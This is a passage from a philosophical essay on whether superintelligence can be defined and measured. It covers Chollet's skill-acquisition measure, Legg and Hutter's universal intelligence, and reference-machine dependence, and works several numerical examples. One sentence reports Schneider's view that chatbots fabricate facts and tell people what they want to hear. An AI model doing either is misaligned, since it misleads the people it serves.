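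He argues that a brain can run any program, limited only by its speed and memory, and that people can extend both, because anyone who builds a computer faster than the brain can use the same technology to speed up human thought. He also argues that if some concept seemed to need special hardware that humans lack, that hardware could only be another computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job.

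As for the software, Deutsch holds that humans are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that this amounts to saying the world is not explicable, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the passage.

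That reply is too quick, because something could be explicable to another mind and not to us, just as quantum theory is explicable to us and not to chimpanzees. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but Rees doubts exactly that. One participant in the discussion remarks that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they couldn't think of it, so our experience of explaining things can't establish that we are universal. LeCun uses the same observation to suggest that we have blind spots, but it doesn't really support either him or Deutsch.

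Another participant objects that running a computation is different from understanding it. He says that as a small child he could have learned to carry out the steps of Boolean logic without knowing why he was doing it or what it had to do with anything else. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I". The participant replies that in such a case the understanding may belong to the person and the pencil together. Barack and Jaegle would presumably agree, given their concept of the agent-in-context.

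Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants, with thoughts no human could ever follow. Like the limit that Wang, Liu and Dougherty propose, it doesn't rule out a mind that thinks as humans do but far faster. Such a machine might well satisfy Bostrom's definition, which is about cognitive performance and doesn't require a new kind of thought. Deutsch can say that people could adopt the same hardware and catch up, but only the augmented humans would keep up, and the machine would still outperform everybody else.

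Universal brains can also differ enormously in their software. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human intellect if someone could make intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, knowing that a creature has universal hardware tells us very little about what it can currently do. LeCun explains human weakness at chess by the brain's slow search and small memory. He thinks these two limits make humans specialists, while Deutsch sets them aside as easily fixed.

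### What Goldfeder and colleagues want from a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI and similar goals by two questions. The first is whether the system must do tasks as soon as it is switched on or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

Whether people consider a system AGI may depend on whether they judge it by what it can do or by what it can learn. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. But he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

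A useful definition, they say, must meet three criteria:

- It must be *feasible*, so that someone could in theory build the thing.
- It must be *internally consistent*, so that "general" really means general.
- It must be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress.

They reject definitions that cover every computable task as infeasible, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem and partly because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a reasonable objection to a goal, but an odd one to make against Legg and Hutter, who were defining a scale, since a scale can be valid even if no system could reach the top of it.

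The inconsistent definitions use the word "general" and then list human tasks. Chollet, for instance, admits that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. They anticipate the reply that this is mere semantics, and answer that a wrong idea of generality leads researchers to aim at copying humans, a goal they consider too narrow. That may be so, but a new name would be enough to meet their objection.

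An error in Goldfeder and colleagues' table of failed definitions illustrates this. The phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" comes from OpenAI's charter, but they list it twice. In one row they credit it to Morris and colleagues, who wrote a 2024 paper on levels of AGI, and fault it as inconsistent because economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks. In another they correctly credit it to OpenAI and fault it as not assessable because an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tests. They do say that some definitions fail in more than one way. But the phrase is explicitly limited to "most economically valuable work", so it is inconsistent only with the word "general" in AGI.

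They then define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills. They expect such systems to combine many specialised parts, because a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the case for specialists depends on how much structure real tasks share.

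### Chollet's measure

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to the one in Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on the paper, uses this definition and keeps the term AGI, which it defines as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

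The *scope* is the set of tasks over which the researcher measures the system. *Priors* are whatever the system has before it starts, such as a built-in method or innate knowledge. *Experience* is the data or practice it receives while learning. *Generalization difficulty* is how much the test situations differ from those its priors and experience prepared it for. If a system can look up the answers, the difficulty is zero and it gets no credit.

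In simplified form, the score on one task is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty as amounts of information, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 12 for both. The first had priors of 1 and experience of 3, so it scores 12/(1 + 3) = 3. The second had priors of 4 and experience of 20, so it scores 12/(4 + 20) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is six times as intelligent as the second, despite their equal skill.

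The division is meant to stop developers from "buying" skill, as ARC Prize puts it, with unlimited priors or training data. Chen criticises the definition for assuming unlimited data and computing power. This seems to be a misreading, since the formula counts every bit of data against the learner.

This measure improves on the first step of the argument against superintelligence. An ant that navigates perfectly by instinct owes nearly all of its success to priors, so it scores close to zero. However, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to it.

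SAI's measure of speed doesn't account for whether a system's knowledge came from its makers. A system with a lot of relevant knowledge built in will adapt quickly, and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend giving systems generic knowledge first through *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. Chollet would count such knowledge as a prior and lower the system's score for it. Speed is probably the better measure for estimating how soon a machine could take over a job, while Chollet's ratio is better for judging whether the machine or its makers did the clever part.

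### Whether speed of adaptation avoids the choice of tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues think that definitions based on doing tasks need an endless list of tests, while definitions based on learning have a clear measure, which is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But that speed can only be measured on particular tasks. One system may learn board games quickly and laundry slowly, and another may do the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone must choose the new tasks and decide how much each one counts.

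Chollet accepts this openly. He makes the scope part of his definition and deliberately limits it to human-like tasks. His full formula also weights each task by the value we place on skill at it. So he has chosen a weighting, but he hasn't refuted the third step of the argument, that no weighting is privileged.

SAI depends on a choice of tasks that is implicit in the word "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside the human domain only if they are useful, in order to exclude infinitely many useless ones. They admit that they haven't defined utility, but mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and say that the choice between them makes little difference to their argument.

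Whether a machine is an SAI can depend on what "utility" means. For example, a machine might be able to learn to trade shares within microseconds but not to interpret whale calls, when humans can do neither. It may qualify if utility means economic value, but not if utility means whatever the public agrees is worth doing and the public cares about whales. Someone has to judge which tasks are important, and two reasonable people could disagree about the same machine.

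Which learner adapts faster also depends on whether speed is measured per hour or per example. Suppose a program reaches master level at a game overnight, after playing a million games against itself, while a person takes ten years and ten thousand games. The program learned far faster per hour, but the person needed only a hundredth as many games. Chen objects that machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so a definition based on learning efficiency would already place AI far above humans. That holds if efficiency means skill per hour, but not necessarily if it means skill per example.

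Even with one task and one unit, the ranking of two learners may depend on how long they have been learning. Chen points out that learning curves have different shapes, and that one student may start fast and slow down near the end while another does the opposite. Suppose that learner A's skill after *t* hours is 60*t*/(*t* + 5), and that learner B's is 100*t*/(*t* + 25). A learns quickly at first but stays below 60, while B starts more slowly and approaches 100.

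| Hours of practice | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 29 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 57 | 80 |

A is well ahead at 10 hours, but the curves cross at 25 hours, and B is well ahead at 100. Comparing how long each takes to reach a fixed level doesn't help, because the answer depends on the level. A reaches a level of 40 in 10 hours and B takes almost 17, but B reaches 75 in 75 hours and A never reaches it.

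Wang, Liu and Dougherty propose measuring intelligence by how fast ability is currently rising, which gives another answer. At 10 hours A is more skilled, but B already counts as more intelligent, because B is gaining about 2 points an hour and A about 1.3. B has been gaining faster since a little before the sixth hour. None of these measures is wrong. A is the better hire for an employer who needs a worker by next week, and B for one who is planning for next year.

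Crossing curves don't make every comparison arbitrary. If a machine's curve lay above every human's from the first hour onwards, on every task in the set, the machine would beat every human at any deadline or level. But Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists, which makes such a result look unlikely for any single machine.

They reject AGI, and they object to Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against humans, a comparison they consider irrelevant to reaching superhuman ability. Yet their own term includes the word "superhuman", and their definition requires an SAI to exceed humans at any task humans can do. That is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that the definition is about learning tasks rather than doing them. The definition also relies on the human list of tasks that they called circular, and nobody can apply it without saying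 which humans the machine must beat. It sets no time limit, so a machine that needed fifty years to learn plumbing would still qualify if it ended up better than human plumbers.

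## The view that one scale can cover all environments

Chollet measures how efficiently an agent learns human-like tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues measure how fast it learns useful ones, so both measures require somebody to decide which tasks count. Legg and Hutter try to avoid that decision by counting every environment that a computer could simulate. They give more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, regardless of how much anyone cares about them. If this works, the third step of the argument against superintelligence is false, because one weighting is better justified than the others.

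### How universal intelligence works

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

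The agent has to work out from its rewards what it is meant to do, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The goal is therefore part of the environment, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments.

An agent's *universal intelligence*, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. What happens inside the agent doesn't matter, and a person pressing buttons counts as an agent.
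- μ (mu) is an environment, which is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The sum includes only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a long random string usually has no short program.
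- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

The cap on total reward deals with the problem of crossing learning curves, where the better of two learners depends on the deadline. Legg and Hutter give each environment its own schedule of rewards instead of imposing one deadline, and the sum includes environments that reward early success and others that reward late success.

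Legg and Hutter can't give every environment equal weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler environments more weight, following *Occam's razor*, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is so much simpler. This weighting rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

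The measure rewards good reasoning only on average, because a particular environment can penalize it. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" Whoever says "Yes" gets the note. A sensible person soon learns to say "Yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who says it to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

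### Superintelligence with no task named

Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. An agent does better if it keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually picks that action. An agent that also takes its last two moves into account does better still, because it can learn, for example, that switching between up and down always earns a reward. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the agent that only keeps a table. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess has a fairly long description and so a small weight, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in other environments.

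AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale. They present it as "a super intelligent agent". Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can do this exactly, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment.

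On this scale, an agent is more intelligent than any human if its Υ is higher than any human's, and it is a superintelligence if its Υ is far higher. Both claims are meaningful without a specified task. Unlike an IQ score, an agent's Υ doesn't depend on who else has taken the test.

The scale does not depend on how much computing an agent uses, so it conflicts with Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter think that adding limited resources to the definition is superfluous if every real system has them. They think it would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the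 ordinary meaning of "intelligent", although Wang could reply that he is describing a different property.

A bigger worry is that a machine could score close to AIXI while failing in every environment with a very long description, including perhaps any realistic hospital or war. Since the weights have a finite sum, all these environments together contribute almost nothing to the score. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent can also do well on this kind of test by memorising what AIXI would do for some finite number of initial steps. Legg and Hutter accept such agents as intelligent because they judge an agent only by how well it performs.

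Nobody knows how humans would score on Υ. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. So a machine might outscore every human by being slightly better at tiny puzzles. That result would be definite, but it wouldn't make the machine a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires beating humans in the domains that interest us.

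### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The formula also assumes that we can add up rewards from different environments. Oldenburg and colleagues regard this as the realist assumption at the formula's core, and pluralists reject it because they think success at chess and success at finding a nest have no common unit. Realists have a fairly good answer. Chess with a reward of 1 for a win and chess with a reward of 0.5 for a win are separate environments, and the sum includes both. We don't need to set an exchange rate between chess and nests by hand, because it follows from the weights of all these versions.

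That makes the weights even more important, and they depend on the language we use to write the shortest program for each environment. Legg and Hutter measure program length on a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the first environment has a 2-bit description and the second has a 4-bit description, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. A's total is 0.9/4 + 0.2/16 = 0.2375, and B's is 0.3/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.125. On another machine, the description lengths are reversed.

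| Description lengths | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 4 bits | 0.2375 | 0.125 |
| 4 bits and 2 bits | 0.10625 | 0.21875 |

A is nearly twice as intelligent as B on the first machine, and B is more than twice as intelligent as A on the second. Each agent behaves exactly the same way in both cases.

Any universal machine can simulate any other, given a suitable translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to the description of any environment. Because of this *invariance theorem*, mathematicians are usually content to leave the reference machine unspecified. But a difference of *c* bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^*c*, which is 1,024 when *c* is 10. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent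 agents as long as the reference machines are simple.

### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They take any behaviour that a computer could produce, such as always doing nothing, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but never rewards it again once it does anything else. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight.

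An AIXI that reasons with those weights will also do nothing, because it expects to lose everything if it acts. Doing nothing produces the same observations whether or not the danger is real, so the agent can't discover that the danger is imaginary. It will act only when it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior", because they can make AIXI conform to any ideology.

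Three results about the intelligence scale follow:

- If we keep the original scale but build AIXI with a different reference machine, AIXI's score can come as close as we like to the lowest possible score. The dogmatic weights only have to enforce a bad enough policy.
- If we keep the original AIXI but change the scale, AIXI can also fail. Suppose that AIXI's first action would be to go left. We put 99% of the weight on an environment where going left means no reward ever, and any other first action means full reward forever. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while an agent that goes right scores at least 0.99.
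- For any agent that a computer could run, some reference machine puts it almost at the top of the scale. On one such machine, the agent that does nothing is very nearly the most intelligent agent possible.

Changing the reference machine affects pure prediction much less, adding only a limited number of errors. A predictor sees the next symbol in a sequence whatever it guessed, so it can learn from its mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, and may never try the one that would have revealed its mistake.

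Agents can also be compared without weights, by dominance over all environments instead of over a finite list of tasks. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it in this way. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal over all the environments a computer could simulate, so dominance over those environments can't rank any agent above another.

Suppose that B dominates A. Since B does better than A somewhere, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Say A presses a red button there and B presses a blue one. A programmer can write an environment that replays the history up to that point, then pays full reward forever if the agent presses red and nothing if it presses blue. A does better than B in this environment, so B doesn't dominate A after all. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment" because it favors A over B. It needs only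 a short, finite list of states, so excluding complicated environments wouldn't rule it out.

The best scientist in history therefore doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing. This looks absurd, and a realist can fairly say that an environment built only to reward red buttons shouldn't count for much, but that is a judgment about how to weight environments. Anyone who includes every environment has to choose weights, and the ranking of the agents then depends on the reference machine.

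### The No Free Lunch theorem

Chollet relied on the no free lunch theorem when he tied intelligence to specific problems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider methods that search for the best of a finite number of points. A method evaluates one point at a time and uses all the earlier results to choose the next. They prove that every method has the same average performance over all possible assignments of values to points, counted equally. More exactly, let *f* be an assignment of values and *d* a possible sequence of values from the first *m* evaluations. The sum of the probabilities P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) over all possible *f* is the same for every method *a*.

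An example with three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, shows why. Each point has the value yes or no, so there are eight possible functions. One searcher looks at the points in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and another in the order *c*, *a*, *b*. We count how many looks each needs to find a yes.

| Function | *a* | *b* | *c* | Looks, starting at *a* | Looks, starting at *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | none to find | none to find |
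| 2 | no | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the functions contain a yes. Each searcher needs one look for four of them, two looks for two and three looks for one, an average of 11/7, or about 1.6 looks. A cleverer rule would not lower this average. By the same theorem, a method that moves towards higher values is no better on average at finding the highest point than one that moves towards lower values.

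But counting all eight functions equally is a strong assumption, as Yudkowsky's coin example showed. If we find a yes at both *a* and *b*, only functions 7 and 8 are still possible, and they count equally, so we have learned nothing about *c*.

Now suppose that in the actual world, once a point is yes, every later point is yes too. Trying on jackets in order of size works this way, since any jacket larger than one that goes on will also go on. Only functions 1, 2, 4 and 8 can then occur. If there is a yes, the searcher who starts at *c* always finds one in one look, while the searcher who starts at *a* needs two on average. Starting at *c* is therefore better in this world, which doesn't contradict the theorem. Wolpert and Macready themselves say that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems that actually arise, which is why many search methods work well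 in practice.

The theorem also counts only how many different points a method evaluates, not how long the method takes or how often it returns to the same point. So a searcher that works a thousand times faster, or remembers where it has been, can still beat its rivals by any ordinary standard.

So the theorem doesn't support Chollet's inference. It shows that we can't rank methods without some assumption about which problems are more likely, but the assumption can be very broad. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because they don't weight environments equally.

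This reply is correct, but Leike and Hutter found a similar result within universal intelligence. On one reference machine, all agents with the same finite lifetime get the same score. Every program for this machine begins with a code that scrambles the agent's actions, like rewiring the buttons on a game controller. The codes for all possible scramblings have the same length and so the same weight, which means the agent's choice of actions makes no difference to its total score. The tie holds only for the chosen lifetime, so agents that live longer can still get different scores.

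### Natural machines and worlds like ours

The reference machines in these proofs look contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The scrambling machine, for instance, has no short programs. If we could say which machines are natural, and they all gave roughly the same ranking, one scale would still cover all environments.

In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural universal machines. He proposed moving at random from one machine to another, with moves more likely when the translation program between the two is short. If the share of time spent at each machine were stable in the long run, the machines visited most would be the natural ones. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists.

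Another idea is to allow only machines that have short translation programs to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. Their own figures also suggest that the requirement might not exclude even a dogmatic machine on which AIXI does nothing unless the expected reward for doing nothing falls below 1/1,024. That machine can imitate the standard machine with only 10 extra bits. A translation program in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the standard machine, the threshold and the policy, and "do nothing" is about as short as a policy can be.

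Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols that the reference machine may have. They also describe a test that is less sensitive to the choice of machine, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test. It uses letter sequences for which one continuation is so much simpler than any other that it will be the simplest on most reasonable machines. After *a*, *d*, *g*, *j*, for example, the answer is *m*. But Legg and Hutter criticise the C-Test because it only involves completing sequences, and success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

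Realists can also try to show that changing the weights doesn't reverse large differences in ability. Suppose agent C scores 0.9 and 0.7 in two environments, and agent D scores 0.3 and 0.8. C leads by 0.6 in the first and D by 0.1 in the second, so D ranks higher only if the second environment has more than six times the weight of the first. Reference machines whose weights for these two environments differ by no more than a factor of six will usually rank the agents the same way. This is probably the best that realists can do with a universal scale. It may be enough to rank a human above a bacterium, but a human and a good learning program could easily be too close to rank.

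The other option is to count only environments with regularities like those in our world. Yudkowsky did this when he ranked methods of predicting coins, and it excludes worlds that reward red buttons for no reason. But we have to say which regularities our world has and how much each matters, because the kind of structure affects which agent does best. If the jackets in the example ran from large to small, only functions 1, 5, 7 and 8 could occur, and the searcher who starts at *a* would win. A scale based on our world could still rank very different agents without anyone naming a task. However, it would be universal only for agents who live here, and people who disagreed about how much social life should count compared with physics would still disagree about close cases.

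### Bennett's objective bounds

Weinbaum and Veitas object instead that the scheme assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, and that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose responses nobody can determine in advance. The second objection seems too strong. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it can include an opponent who learns, provided that a computer could simulate that opponent. The objection about the boundary is harder to answer, because a real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings.

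The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett builds a theory on this point in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same string of bits could play chess on one machine and print nonsense on another. He calls ignoring this *computational dualism*, since it separates software from hardware much as Descartes separated mind from body. His main example is AIXI. He thinks Leike and Hutter's results are what we should expect if we judge an agent apart from whatever interprets it.

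Bennett instead treats thinking as a process that is part of the environment. He equates intelligence with the ability to generalise and adapt, so he belongs with the theorists who define intelligence as adaptation. But he thinks we can make objective claims about intelligence, including about its upper limit.

Bennett replaces simplicity with *weakness*. A rule is weaker if it constrains the agent less while still meeting the requirements of the task. A child who has memorised twenty sums has a rule that covers only those sums, while a child who has learned to add has a rule that covers them and countless others. The second child's rule is weaker in Bennett's sense and more likely to cover the next sum. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a later summary of the theory, explains that weakness measures what a rule does, whereas simplicity measures how it is written.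 This is an advantage because translating a rule into another language can change its length but not what it does.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why weak rules should generalise. An agent has seen two cases. Rule X covers those two and one more, while rule Y covers those two and three more. Suppose the full task consists of the two known cases plus any selection of the others, with every selection equally likely. X covers 2 of the possible tasks and Y covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so Y is four times as likely to cover the full task.

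The count depends on every selection being "equally likely". Bennett also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is a choice of weighting, as is Legg and Hutter's preference for short descriptions. Preferring weaker rules also seems to leave part of the No Free Lunch problem unsolved. If *a* and *b* are both yes, weakness favours a rule that covers *c* over a rule that doesn't mention *c*. But "*a*, *b* and *c* are all yes" and "*a* and *b* are yes and *c* is no" cover equally many cases, so neither is weaker, and the agent needs another reason to prefer one.

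The theory also does not fully remove the problem of interpretation. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* describes the theory as moving that problem outside the environment. Because the hardware is now part of what we are judging, we can't change an agent's score just by choosing a different interpreter for its software. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are possible before anyone can count them.

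Bennett's upper bound does not provide a universal scale either. He states it for a given task and says that no system could reach it in practice. Like the shortest possible time for running 100 metres, the bound is objective because it doesn't depend on who is judging. But the running limit applies only to that distance, and it can't be used to decide whether a sprinter is a better athlete than a swimmer. Bennett's theory may well show that performance on a task has a limit that nobody chose, but not that one agent can be more intelligent than another when no task is specified.

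## The view that superintelligence needs a list of tasks but no single scale

Bennett's upper bound applies to one task at a time. If every limit and score belongs to a particular task, comparing two minds gives a list of results instead of one number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against combining these results into one number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they hold that any overall score is arbitrary, because there are a huge number of kinds of goals and environments and no uniquely correct way to divide or weight them.

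They imagine a researcher who sorts cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, tests a system on all of them and reports that its intelligence is 3.56. Another researcher could always choose types and weights that are about as plausible and give a very different number.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the view they reject the *linear model*. It places all minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent, with narrow AI below us, AGI at about our level and superintelligence above. They point out that people who predict an intelligence explosion often rely on this model, because an exponential curve of intelligence needs a vertical axis.

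Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think the human level is a poor marker on the scale. They argue that it shifts; for example, people regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they object that it favours whatever humans are good at, such as learning a language. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, so they ask why apes aren't the standard.

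### Savants and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Schneider (2024), who uses the term *savant system* in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* for an AI that far exceeds humans in some ways and has serious deficits in others. She thought the chatbots of the time were savants. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they were more likely than most adults to make up facts and tell people what they wanted to hear.

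Schneider contrasts savants with what she calls *strict AGI*, a system that behaves just like a normal human on cognitive tasks. She doubts that anyone will build one, because developers would have to hold back abilities that are already superhuman just to satisfy a definition. A savant might lose its deficits one by one and become a superintelligence without ever being at the human level. People who wait for strict AGI as a warning could miss this transition.

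*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) had earlier used the word "savant" more narrowly, for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the idea of savant syndrome offensive, and they introduce the term *strange intelligence* for minds whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. Strangeness is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. Most people find a dog's intelligence less strange than an octopus's, and an AI's stranger than either.

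One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises objects under a huge range of conditions but can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, a mistake no human would make need not mean that the classifier is far below our level, as it might if intelligence were a single scale. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else a language model can do.

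Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we should drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They argue convincingly that these are not stages on a single scale. It is less clear that we should also drop the term "superintelligence", because a machine that beat us at everything would rank above us on any reasonable scale.

### Dominance

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) make this point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody that pretends to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human. They write that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. In their mock argument, any machine will surely be larger than humans on some of these measures and smaller on others, so the prediction of larger machines is too ill-defined even to be wrong.

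The joke works because a cargo ship is taller, wider and heavier than any person, so we don't have to decide how much height matters compared with weight. Philosophers who study value have a similar principle, *Strong Pareto*, which says that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. *Dimensions of Value* (Hedden and Muñoz, 2024) defends this principle against recent counterexamples.

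Suppose a human and two AI systems, A and B, each do four tasks scored out of 100. The scores are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Plain average | Average if task 4 counts 0.4 and the others 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 30 | 75 | 66 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A, a savant, leads B by 75 to 70 when all the tasks count equally, but B leads by 70 to 66 when task 4 counts twice as much as the others. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. A researcher who wants to penalise uneven scores might multiply the four scores and take the fourth root instead of averaging them. A then gets about 68 and B gets 70, so B leads even though the tasks count equally.

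Whether A is more intelligent than B therefore depends on how someone weights the tasks, but B scores 70 to the human's 50 under every weighting. Only B dominates the human, because A does worse than the human on task 4.

One system can dominate another even on the most radical reading of the argument against superintelligence, on which performances on different tasks have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces incommensurability to ancient Greek geometry and the side and diagonal of a square. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Similarly, if we scored task 1 in chess rating points and task 2 in correct diagnoses, averaging the scores might make no sense, but we could still see that B was ahead of the human on both.

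But adding a task can end dominance. Suppose B scores 40 on a fifth task and the human again scores 50. B no longer dominates the human, although B hasn't changed. B's plain average is now 64, and its weighted average stays above the human's as long as the fifth task gets less than two-thirds of the total weight. Ranking B above the human therefore depends on the choice of weights, which dominance was supposed to avoid.

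When two agents already perform differently on some task in the list, adding tasks can only remove one's dominance over the other. In the extreme case, where the list includes all environments, no agent dominates another, because Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is then Pareto optimal.

Splitting a task can have the same effect. Stockfish dominates every human at chess if winning games is the only task, but not if judging the drawn position it misjudged counts as a second. Its game results already combine such positions with ordinary ones, in the proportion they come up in play. So although dominance needs no weights between tasks, the score on any broad task still depends on how the cases within it are weighted. This is a fairly mild problem when the task comes with a natural mix of cases, as a doctor's patients do, but a worse one for a task like "reasoning", where somebody has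 to choose the mix.

### What "virtually all" requires

Bostrom's superintelligence must greatly exceed human performance in *virtually all* domains of interest, while Good's machine must far surpass humans in every intellectual activity. Schneider's definition is also stricter than Bostrom's, describing a superintelligence as an AI that outsmarts humans "in every way possible".

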